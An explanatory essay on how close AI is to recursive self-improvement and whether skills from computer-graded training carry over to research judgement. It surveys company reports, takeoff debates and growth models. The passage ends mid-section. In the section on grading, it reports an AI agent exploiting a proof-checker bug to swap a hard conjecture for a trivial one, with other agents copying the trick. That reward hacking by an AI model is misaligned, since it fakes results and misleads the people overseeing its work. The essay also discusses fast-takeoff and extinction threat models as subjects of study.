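# Unpredictable generalisation and how close AI is to recursive self-improvement

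## What recursive self-improvement is, and why it depends on how skills carry over

Recursive self-improvement happens when AI systems improve the process that produces their successors, and those successors then improve it further. The idea dates from the 1960s. In 2026 two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, each published an account of their progress towards it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, its model, now writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase.

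Much of what AI still lacks is outside coding. Anthropic illustrates the gap with the stages of an engineer's career. New engineers get a specified task, such as repairing a broken export button. More experienced engineers get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and work out the method themselves. The most senior engineers decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic says Claude can find its own method for reaching a given goal, but is still much worse than people at choosing goals. Research judgement, which researchers often call "research taste", consists of choosing questions, designing informative experiments and knowing when to give up on a direction.

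Companies train their models mostly on work that a computer can mark right or wrong, and nobody has an easy way to mark research judgement. How soon AI could improve itself with little human help therefore depends partly on whether skills learned on computer-marked work carry over to research judgement.

### A tool in AI research, or its director

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), uses it broadly for AI that helps advance its own research and development, with better systems advancing it further. By that definition, weak loops are arguably already running, for example where software searches for better network designs or helps engineers lay out chips. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says "We are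 not there yet". According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. The two companies may agree on the facts but use different thresholds.

An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, describes the same split across the industry. Some companies count any use of AI feedback to improve models as recursive self-improvement, while others count only AI that pursues improvement by itself. Elon Musk drew on both definitions when he said that each of his company's Grok models "is built by the one before it", then clarified that the process was not yet fully automated.

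Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity, sorts these claims into weak and strong recursion. Weak recursion occurs when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. For example, smiths used iron to make iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. Strong recursion would require a technology that can plan and carry out the development of its successor on its own, which has never happened as far as Ball knows. He expects that even weak recursion could speed up AI progress beyond anything seen so far within about a year.

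He tells the two apart by asking who specifies the tasks. He applies this test to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Ball suspects that human researchers did most of the specifying. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The findings METR did publish support his suspicion for now. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that humans remain in control and use the models largely as research assistants, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

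The same point applies to OpenAI's own milestones. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that people can give clearly specified research tasks, including ones that would take an experienced researcher several days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI's next target, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. The automated researcher would need a good deal more research judgement than the intern.

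Recursive self-improvement also requires the improver itself to get better. A program that tunes another program a thousand times may produce a much better program without becoming any better at tuning. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of the field, Wen (2026) therefore insists that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement. Wen finds that existing systems become better improvers in limited settings, but that no study yet establishes self-improvement that accelerates reliably.

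### From self-improvement to a fast takeoff

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician Irving John Good made the classic argument for where such a process could lead. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones in turn, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

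Good's argument relies heavily on his definition. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity has research judgement by definition, so Good doesn't have to explain how it acquired that judgement. Real systems acquire abilities unevenly. A system can be superhuman at making a program run faster but mediocre at deciding which program is worth having, and Good's second step does not automatically follow for such a system.

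Writers since Good have used several terms for the outcome, often interchangeably, but the distinctions are useful. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict one once AI agents automate AI research. An explosion is software-driven if better algorithms and training on existing chips are enough to produce it. A fast takeoff is a move from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI in months or less. An explosion could fall short of a fast takeoff if it began late or ended early.

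Recursive self-improvement guarantees neither of them. In the extreme case that Genewein and colleagues discuss, the growth rate itself rises as the systems get better. They add that frictions in finite systems typically slow such growth into an S-curve long before anything becomes infinite, and that nobody knows when that slowdown would come for AI research. Even with full automation, the outcome depends on the returns to research effort, which growth models call *r*.

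### How companies train a model

Training a current model begins with pretraining, in which a large neural network learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of human writing. The network is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts these numbers to reduce the errors. The collection includes many papers in which scientists explain why they ran one experiment and dropped another. The network learns to continue such papers, but this falls short of being able to make those decisions well.

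Further training turns this text predictor into something that follows instructions and completes tasks. The stage that matters most here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits with many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics. In its simplest form it runs as follows:

1. The model receives a task with a checkable result, such as a bug to fix in a program that comes with its own tests.
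2. It makes many attempts, each with its own reasoning and actions.
3. A checking program examines every attempt and returns a reward *R*, say 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.
4. The training software adjusts the model's numbers so that the text and actions of the successful attempts become more likely, and the cycle repeats with fresh tasks.

The procedure raises the average value of *R*. Two passing attempts count the same, even if one rests on an insight and the other on a lucky guess. The procedure doesn't directly reinforce a quality that never affects *R*, so such a quality can improve only as a side effect.

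A gradable task is one whose result a computer can check automatically and at little expense. Training favours these tasks because it requires a vast number of results to be checked, and a test suite can check one in seconds where an expert might need a day. This preference matters more as the later stages of training grow. Over the past year, Genewein and colleagues write, these stages, which often consist of artificial reinforcement learning tasks and carefully selected data, have started to match and overtake pretraining in the computing power they use.

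Some ways of grading an AI's work are more reliable than others. PyTorchKR's *재귀적 자기 개선(RSI, Recursive Self-Improvement) 기법에 대한 서베이 연구 (2/2)* (2026), a Korean-language summary of a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks them. Formal verifiers, which check proofs mechanically, are the most reliable, followed by the results of running code, then AI models trained as judges, and finally signals that a model derives from its own outputs. According to the survey, demonstrated self-improvement is strongest where the checking is most reliable. The survey presents this as a qualitative pattern, and nobody has established a quantitative law.

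Companies are trying to extend checking to messier tasks. The forum post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes how a data company hires an expert in, say, cross-border leveraged buyouts to build a simulated workplace with documents, spreadsheets and a list of criteria for success. AI laboratories buy thousands of these environments. The list makes a task easier to grade, but it captures only what the expert thought to write down.

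Even checkers that look reliable can have exploitable flaws. Genewein and colleagues recount a study in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a conjecture for a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly to other agents. Standards in mathematics are unusually exact, so a checklist for good research would presumably be even easier to game.

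### One research project, part by part

Suppose a team suspects that removing near-duplicate passages from the training text would make a model better at reasoning. The project might go like this.

| Part of the project | In this example | Can a computer grade it cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Preferring duplicates to a dozen other ideas | Hardly: the rejected ideas never get a trial |
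| Designing the experiment | Picking model sizes, comparisons and a measure of reasoning | In small part: a program can check cost, but not whether the result will settle anything |
| Coding | Writing the filter that finds duplicates | Yes: tests show whether it works |
| Running | Training the models without crashes or wasted chips | Yes: logs and timings show it |
| Interpreting | Deciding whether a small gain is real | In part: the statistics are checkable, the explanation often is not |
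| Deciding what next | Scaling up, repeating or dropping the idea | Hardly: the verdict may take months and a costly training run |

The gradable parts of a research project come in the middle and have traditionally taken up many of the working hours. The beginning and end determine whether those hours were worth spending. In optimisation problems, someone else has already handled the beginning and end. For example, Anthropic gives every new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. This is real research work, and it is fully gradable because a person fixed the goal and the measure of success beforehand.

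OpenAI has classified its own agents' work using a scheme from the research institute Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It reports that agent output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but that high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the total. This may understate how much planning agents do, because the count measures volume of text and a decision to abandon a project takes few words, whoever makes it. Still, the result is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people judge which ideas and results to pursue.

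Better software alone may not make it possible to grade the ends of the project. A good question can yield a null result and a poor one can succeed by luck, so a single outcome is weak evidence of the quality of the judgement behind it. Genewein and colleagues describe the same difficulty for open-ended goals such as scientific progress, where sparse feedback makes evaluation slow and progress noisy. They call the wider difficulty the "Evaluation Problem" and think it could make self-improvement stall or degenerate.

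### How much transfer, and how well anyone can predict it

Generalisation is how a trained model behaves on inputs and tasks unlike those in its training. Transfer is the part of generalisation at issue here: a gain on one kind of task that training on another kind causes. If *A* is the task in training and *B* the task of interest, then

transfer from *A* to *B* = (score on *B* after training on *A*) − (score on *B* before training on *A*).

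The subtraction is needed because a model that writes excellent code and also proposes sensible experiments may have learned the second skill from scientific papers during pretraining, not from its training on code. A company may also change its data, methods and model size between releases, so comparing two consecutive products rarely isolates the effect of any one change. Transfer can also be negative, meaning that training on one task makes the model worse at another.

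Whether a skill carries over also depends on how different the new task is. Practice at fixing Python programs may well help with another programming language, where success looks much the same. Recursive self-improvement requires skills to carry over between less similar tasks, from passing tests to deciding which experiment deserves a month of computing time. Salvaggio argues that stronger results on verifiable tasks do not imply progress in the other abilities that self-improvement would need. That is logically correct, but the progress may still happen.

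Besides relying on transfer from other skills, companies could train research judgement directly, if they found good enough ways to grade it, or draw out more of what models already learned in pretraining. Anthropic calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's methods can produce this ability at all. If research judgement stays difficult to grade, whether models acquire it will depend heavily on transfer.

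Researchers can measure how much transfer there is by experiment, at least for tasks they can score. To find out how predictable it is, someone also has to write down the expected gain before the training run and compare it with the actual gain afterwards. Transfer might be small but predictable, in which case companies would know which abilities they still had to build by hand. It could also be large on average but so erratic that forecasts for any particular ability would be unreliable.

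Predictions about how skills carry over can be wrong in either direction. A skill may appear that nobody trained for. Anthropic suggests that research taste could develop as explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles did, which AI systems failed at for a time and then learned to do well. An unexpected skill of this kind could bring fully autonomous research sooner than anyone had prepared for. A skill that everyone expected may also fail to appear. A laboratory might train its models heavily on experiments with fixed goals and find them no better at choosing the goals, which could delay fully autonomous research for years even as scores on gradable tasks kept rising.

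## The arguments for and against a fast takeoff through transfer

The best-known arguments about whether skills will carry over far enough for a fast takeoff come from essays and online debates, not experiments. They draw on human evolution, the daily work of AI research and the way companies train models today. Several depend on assumptions about transfer that are either unstated or acknowledged guesses.

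### Human evolution and sudden general ability

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, put the case from evolution in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It runs as follows:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts. The largest visible difference is that human brains are three or four times bigger.
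2. The brains of human ancestors grew in small steps, and no step added a special module for engineering.
3. Humans can nevertheless go to the moon, and chimpanzees cannot.
4. Small improvements can therefore carry a mind past a threshold where its practical abilities leap, and this can probably happen to AI as well.

They compare the threshold to nuclear fission. A chain reaction in uranium dies out if each neutron leads, on average, to slightly less than one further neutron, and runs away if it leads to slightly more than one, although the underlying physics has hardly changed.

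The human brain evolved to find food and live in groups, yet it can also do chemistry and economics, which evolution never selected for. If skills transfer similarly in AI, training on code might at some point also produce research judgement, with little warning.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has given two answers. One is that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so their lack of both is weak evidence about what a chimpanzee-sized brain could do if it had been selected for those abilities. AI companies constantly select for useful work, so AI's usefulness should rise steadily, without a long flat stretch followed by a leap. Richard Ngo quotes this answer at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and calls it the "changing selection pressures argument".

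Christiano also answers that improving AI is one human activity among many. He expects AI to overtake people at some parts of research while people still add value in others, so that research accelerates gradually, over years. In 2022 he predicted that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields.

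Ngo notes that Christiano's gradual takeoff is still much faster than in any mainstream view. Weaker AI systems would already have sped up the world before the strongest ones arrived. This point appears under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress" in the essay that Yudkowsky and Christiano debated in 2021.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects to comparing AI training with human evolution. The animals of one generation perform many billions of steps of learning, but that learning dies with them and only a slight shift in inherited traits passes on. Humans could leap ahead once they began to hand down what they had learned. AI training already preserves what a model learns, so AI has no comparable gain left to make.

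Evolution produced a scientific species only once. That case shows that skills for solving ancestral problems can carry over to science in at least one kind of mind, but not that the same will happen in a network trained on code. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that AI systems had some knowledge of language and science from the start, and that the thresholds that mattered for humans may therefore not exist for AI. So far AI has taken over coding well before planning, which looks more like Christiano's picture. This doesn't refute the threshold view, which allows for smooth progress up to a threshold.

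### AI research as engineering

*Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) argues that a fast takeoff may need little transfer if most AI research is engineering whose results can be graded. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic but says he relies mainly on public information.

His premise is that AI advances mostly through routine work. Researchers take a system that performs well, scale up some aspect of it, see what breaks, fix it and scale up again. Ideas as original as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, are rare. He says AI can already automate much, perhaps all, of this engineering. He concludes that even relatively uncreative AI systems can improve themselves, though more slowly than if they had new ideas of their own. He gives at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement.

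Clark's evidence is a long series of test results. On CORE-Bench, where an agent must reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Recent issues of his newsletter, up to *Import AI 482*, add FrontierML, which covers 21 machine-learning projects from start to finish. People set the goal of each project, but agents choose their own data and network designs and buy computing power from a small budget. With $200, the best agent gained 58.8 points on average, compared with 66.1 for a human researcher.

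Judgement and waiting may limit the benefit of fast engineering. Suppose engineering takes a share *p* of a project's time, and AI makes it *s* times faster. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, the speed-up of the whole project is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The overall speed-up stays below 1/(1 − *p*), however large *s* becomes. The ceiling is tenfold if choosing questions, interpreting results and waiting for experiments take a tenth of the time, and 2.5-fold if they take two fifths. Clark cites Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, which would put the ceiling at 100-fold, but nobody measured that ratio. He grants that it is "not yet clear" how much of AI research, as opposed to engineering, AI can automate.

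A reader's reply under Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025) suggests how fast engineering could help to produce the missing judgement. The reader is defending *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. If people working at today's pace would need five years to get from an AI that fully automates coding to one that can automate all of AI research, a coding AI that made research five times faster would cut that to one year. A threefold speed-up, which the reader finds more likely, would cut it to 20 months. On this argument, people directing the faster research would find a way to produce research judgement, so coding skill would not have to turn into it by itself. However, the five years are a guess about the step that people understand least.

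### Practice in place of transfer

Transfer would also matter less if an AI could practise whatever skills it lacked. It would need to notice which skill was missing, build graded tasks that exercise that skill, and acquire the skill by training on them. Such an AI could learn the skills it needs one at a time, even if getting better at coding did not improve its other abilities.

A comment under the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes how this might work. Thousands of copies of a model would operate like a company inside the company. They would talk to customers, find out which weak skills are holding them back, build the training tasks and update the model. The copies might need a thousand times more data than a person to learn a skill, but with tens of thousands of them gathering it, they could still learn faster. The commenter admits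 that this fails for some skills, such as those learned in war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars.

The argument has some support because posing a problem or checking a solution is often easier than finding the solution. A student reading a textbook can notice a confusion before being able to resolve it. An AI might similarly turn each confusion it notices into a training task, and so advance step by step from familiar to unfamiliar material.

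But knowing what to practise may itself be specific to each field. Some training skills apply everywhere, such as noticing that a training run has become unstable, but others may not. For example, a model may learn to exploit a quirk of its practice tasks, and only a trainer who knows the field can recognise that the trick will fail in real use. So the argument still requires one skill, designing good practice, to transfer between fields.

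To learn research judgement, an AI could in principle set itself thousands of small projects, choose the experiments and score its choices by the results. AI research suits this better than most sciences because the experiments run on computers. Each score would require a training run, though, and choices that work for small models may not work for large ones.

### A loop that improves only what it measures

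In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Tom Reed grants that AI research may become fully automatic and still doubts that a fast takeoff would follow. The title refers to Goodhart's law: once people make a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure. His argument, slightly condensed, is this:

1. AI systems cannot get good at most things without practice.
2. For most tasks, AI companies have writing about the task but no record of people doing it.
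3. More efficient learning does not help where the relevant data does not exist.
4. Simulation cannot fill the gap, because an AI cannot tell whether it has correctly simulated a task it doesn't yet understand.
5. So the missing data will come mainly from deploying AI throughout the economy. An isolated AI that improves itself against tests will raise its scores without gaining the abilities that the scores stand for.

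Reed supports the first premise with the example of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments. Mechanize says each environment takes an engineer a week and repairs one observed failure. His example for the second is the board game Dominion. Language models have read plenty of strategy advice and can write more, but producing advice that looks good is different from winning. He also cites a finding that the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on a well-known coding test. Some of the data cannot exist in advance, because customers reveal what they want only when someone offers them something.

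Unlike Clark, Reed is mainly concerned with transfer from AI research to everything else, such as curing diseases or running companies. An AI could therefore build its own successor, as Clark forecasts, without bringing about a fast takeoff in Reed's sense.

One reply is that people learn unfamiliar jobs quickly, and automated researchers might invent an AI that does too. Reed answers that the researchers could not tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But they would have good records of such problems in some fields, so they could develop the method on some of those fields and test it on the rest. If it worked there, that would be evidence against Reed, at least for fields that have records.

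Even if Reed is right, a takeoff could still be fast. Its speed would depend on how quickly AI spreads through the economy and how much data customers share. A company with many customers could collect data from all of them at once.

### Friction inside the loop

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has helped to train openly released language models, expects self-improvement to be real but "lossy". In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), he writes that explosive recursive self-improvement would require models to keep producing better models, each generation to bring a larger improvement than the last, and the process not to lose efficiency. He thinks friction will undermine all three conditions, so progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential.

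One friction is that AI can automate only a narrow range of research. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says that over 90% of the challenge of later-stage training is getting the last 1–3% of performance without harming the model elsewhere. He also expects diminishing returns from more agents, because a researcher may usefully direct three or four, but few people could think of 300 tasks a day, and copies of one model tend to have similar ideas. Finally, people will continue to decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

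Human limits on ideas and resources matter most while AI lacks research judgement. If AI acquired that judgement, companies would have a strong incentive to let it assign the tasks. The reader who replied under Lambert's earlier essay similarly argues that *AI 2027* concerns systems that beat people at all of AI research, including its messy parts. Lambert's case therefore depends heavily on his doubt that improving single metrics will teach a model to manage many at once.

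The earlier essay also gives a good example of unplanned transfer. While training a model called Tülu 3, Lambert and his colleagues found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find and doubts that anyone could pursue such gains systematically. He may be underrating agents with enough computing power, which could try many options and measure the effects instead of predicting where gains will appear. They would still need a score for every ability they were trying to improve.

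Researchers at METR (2026) list similar reasons why an acceleration might not last, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments, and the possibility that AI's new abilities will be specific to research and development. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming.

### A training programme for every small task

Patel infers from AI companies' spending that they expect their models to keep generalising poorly. The companies are paying for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that training models on each skill in advance would be pointless if they will soon learn on the job as people do. If they won't, he argues, AI that can do most human work is not imminent.

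Patel illustrates the problem with a dinner conversation in which a biologist said that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel thinks that this misses why people are useful. They can adapt when another laboratory prepares its slides differently, or pick up a new small task the next day, without anybody building a training programme for each change.

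Companies may teach skills in advance for a simpler reason. Teaching a model Excel once costs less than having it learn Excel again for every customer. Patel accepts this for common software, but not for the many skills that are specific to one workplace. His inference about the companies' expectations is still weak, because a company that expected much better learners in three years would still want to sell a good product this year.

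Some optimists expect laborious training to first produce an automated AI researcher, which would then discover how to make models learn on the job. Patel finds this very implausible because the automated researcher would lack the basic learning ability of a child. A commenter on his essay replies that AI would only have to speed up ordinary research, so that the remaining 5 to 15 years of work took one to three. Patel's doubts are about the near term. He thinks human-level learning on the job may take another 5 to 10 years, and he expects human-like AI within a decade or two, with explosive effects.

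### A limit at easily checked fields

Thane Ruthenis, an independent AI safety researcher, predicted in 2025 that reinforcement learning would not generalise meaningfully beyond fields where answers are easy to check. He thought that using AI models as judges and letting models reason for longer might help, but only by a fixed amount. He therefore expected no runaway self-improvement in fields where answers are harder to check.

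He bases his argument on how reasoning models developed. Each model seemed able to reason productively only up to a certain length, and companies had to scale up training to extend it. If training had taught the models a compact, general method of reasoning, he would have expected them to reason productively at any length. He expects agents to have similar limits on long projects, which companies will also have to scale up training to extend.

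One possible mechanism is that reinforcement learning directly strengthens only what a model did in its successful attempts, so if a person chose the goal, training does not directly strengthen the model's ability to choose goals.

Those who disagree expect more varied training to solve the problem. Pretraining on many kinds of text gave models broad common sense, and reinforcement learning on many kinds of task might give them a general ability to carry out long projects. Even if skills transfer to only some tasks, AI research might accelerate considerably as the range of those tasks grows.

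Clark describes a test in which scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory asked agents to measure the thermal properties of an unknown material. The agents designed their own heating experiments and used a simulator that was sometimes physically wrong. When the simulator lacked some real physics, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at default settings, and older models failed even at higher settings. Clark sees this as a sign that the most powerful models are becoming better at generalising.

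Knowing when to distrust an instrument is part of research judgement, but the scientists knew the true values and could score the answers exactly, so a company could train a model on similar tasks. The result counts against Ruthenis's view only to the extent that companies had not already done this training, and the scores alone don't show whether they had.

### What a computer can grade, and how far the gains spread

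In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner asks two questions that help show where these disagreements lie. Where, beyond mathematics and coding, can a computer grade answers to hard problems? And how much will gains in those areas spill over into other tasks? Toner thinks AI will keep advancing rapidly only if at least one of the answers is quite favourable.

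| Argument | What can a computer grade? | How far do gains spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Not central to the argument | Perhaps very far, past an unknown threshold |
| Clark | Much of AI research already | Not far, but the research may not need it |
| Self-made practice | Almost any skill, if AI can build the tasks | The skill of designing practice must carry over |
| Reed | Little outside coding without real-world data | Not far |
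| Lambert | Single measures, but not the balance among many | Sometimes, in ways that are hard to plan |
| Patel | Too many small tasks to prepare for | Poorly, until models learn on the job |
| Ruthenis | Easily checked fields | Hardly beyond those fields |

Automatic grading can partly substitute for transfer, so the more a computer can grade, the less transfer has to achieve. Clark can therefore expect rapid automation without expecting much transfer, while the evolutionary argument relies little on grading. The sceptics need both grading and transfer to be limited, because their case is weaker if either is not.

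Toner points out that a question can have a definite answer that is still hard for a computer to check. Whether a chemical reaction will produce a certain substance has a definite answer, but finding it takes a laboratory experiment. A poem that must obey certain constraints has no single right answer, yet a computer can easily check the constraints. Research decisions often lack a single right answer and are also hard to check.

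She sees some clear signs of spillover. Models that trained heavily on mathematics and code learned to notice mistakes, go back and try again, and break problems into smaller ones, skills that should help with almost any task. Products are harder to interpret. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, might owe its quality to transfer from mathematics and code, or to large-scale graded training on browsing. OpenAI has not released enough detail for her to tell which.

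Her own guess falls between the two sides. She expects companies to find ways to grade AI's work automatically in some further areas, but these would cover only a small part of what people want from AI. She also expects enough transfer for small, hand-made collections of examples to produce excellent results on much of the rest. She does not know whether one collection would cover a job as broad as managing an online business or only a task like scheduling a meeting. AI companies would be well placed to use this kind of transfer to teach AI research judgement, because they employ many of the researchers whose decisions they would need as examples.

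### What follows from unpredictability

Toner adds that nobody has a principled understanding of why models generalise as they do, or can predict how well performance on one task will carry over to another. Some writers treat this ignorance as a reason to prepare for an early takeoff, and others as a reason to distrust any claim that takeoff is near. On its own, it is not evidence for either an early or a late date.

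Suppose a forecaster thinks that fully autonomous AI research is six years away if skills carry over about as well as she expects. She then learns that nobody can predict transfer. She now gives a one in four chance that skills carry over much better, which would bring the date forward to two years, and a one in four chance that they carry over much worse, which would delay it to ten. Her average is still six years:

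(¼ × 2) + (½ × 6) + (¼ × 10) = 6.

Her middle estimate is also still six years, but the chance of arrival within three years has risen from zero to 25%, and so has the chance that it takes more than nine. She would need a reason to think that surprises in one direction are larger or more likely than surprises in the other to move the whole forecast earlier or later.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody knows what took human ancestors past their threshold, so nobody can look at a modern AI and tell how close it is to a similar one. They conclude that people should act before AI is slightly better than humans at every mental task, because little time may remain by then.

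This conclusion does not require an earlier average date, but it does require a premise about costs. Let *p* be the chance of an early takeoff, *L* the loss that preparation would prevent and *C* the cost of preparing. Preparing is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

In the example *p* is one quarter, so preparation is worthwhile if it would prevent a loss more than four times its cost. For Yudkowsky and Soares the loss is human extinction, which makes *L* enormous. Their argument also requires that preparation would work and that waiting for better information would be the worse option. When the METR researchers write that they "cannot rule out" an extended and rapid acceleration, they also mean that *p* is above zero, without saying how large it is.

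Patel uses unpredictability to criticise optimistic forecasts. Pretraining improved along a clear trend across many orders of magnitude of computing power, but he writes that no comparable public trend exists for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. He says optimists use the prestige of the pretraining trend to justify their forecasts. The lack of a comparable trend is a good reason to reject confident forecasts of either an early or a late takeoff, since progress could be fast or slow.

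To conclude that a takeoff is far off, a sceptic needs a further premise. One could be the assumption that progress will continue skill by skill unless someone shows otherwise. Reed instead notes that companies have been scaling up reinforcement learning for well over a year, and says he would have expected them to demonstrate broad transfer by now if they had found it. The strength of that evidence depends on how much companies would reveal, and Toner observes that they usually release very little about how they train new products.

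## Models of growth and where transfer enters them

Good expected an intelligence explosion once machines could design better machines. Economists have since modelled this feedback loop with equations. In their models, research effort produces better AI, which adds to research effort, but the loop can fade because ideas also get harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that farming, drug development and computer hardware have all needed many more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress.

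### The threshold at r = 1

Chan and colleagues start from a standard economic model of innovation. *A* stands for the quality of AI software, for example how many AI workers a company can run on a fixed stock of chips. *E* stands for the amount of research labour. Software then improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ.

Lambda (λ) measures how much more progress comes from having more researchers at once. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and duplicated work would push λ lower. Beta (β) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. The threshold follows in four steps:

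1. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate, *E*^λ / *A*^β.
2. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. *E* therefore grows in proportion to *A*.
3. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the top of the fraction by 2^λ and the bottom by 2^β.
4. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises with every doubling, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

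The returns to research effort are *r* = λ/β. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, holds steady if it equals 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues expect *r* to fall below 1 eventually, because AI will run into computational and physical limits.

Transfer enters at the second step. Software improvements can also make each AI system more capable without adding copies. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, and call this assumption "potentially questionable". A system that has improved only at coding may contribute little to choosing experiments.

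The assumption is easy to relax. Suppose a 1% rise in *A* adds θ% to research labour, where θ (theta) can differ from 1. The growth rate then varies with *A*^(θλ − β), and acceleration requires

θ × *r* > 1.

θ has to be above 0.83 if *r* is 1.2, but only above 0.53 if *r* is 1.9. θ could be greater than 1. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius, so a gain in ability could be worth more than the same gain in numbers.

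### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues take their values of *r* from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by Epoch AI. The central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and *r* could plausibly be below 1 in two of the three subfields.

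To estimate how fast progress might accelerate, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. A tenfold acceleration takes about eight and a half doublings. Software improvements currently halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability every 4.5 months, so Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months for the first doubling. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, after which AI would make a year's worth of today's progress in about five weeks.

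The calculation starts from full automation and assumes that *r* stays constant and that there is no other bottleneck. The value of λ is also surprisingly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, while models of this type usually assume that researchers get in each other's way. With the same *r* but λ capped at 1, the calculation gives about 23 months.

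Ho and Whitfill themselves say that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. They measured research labour by counting how many people published papers in each subfield, which leaves out those in neighbouring fields whose work also helped.

Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the gains credited to better software may have depended on having more chips. The transformer, for example, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. If so, *r* would be lower than the historical estimates when the stock of chips is fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, so the true value could be higher.

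### How strong the loop is now

People still do much of the work, so the condition for full automation doesn't yet describe any company. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI's present contribution is already enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires

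(return to research) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in AI ability from better software) > 1,

with each term measured as a percentage response to a 1% change. The return to research plays the part of *r*, and the other two terms multiplied together play the part of θ.

They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. They roughly estimate that software efficiency and research effort each triple every year, which makes the return to research about 1. Tripling the computing power used in training has added about seven ECI points, and they assume that tripling software efficiency does the same. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points have to triple research effort again, which is about 15% more effort per point.

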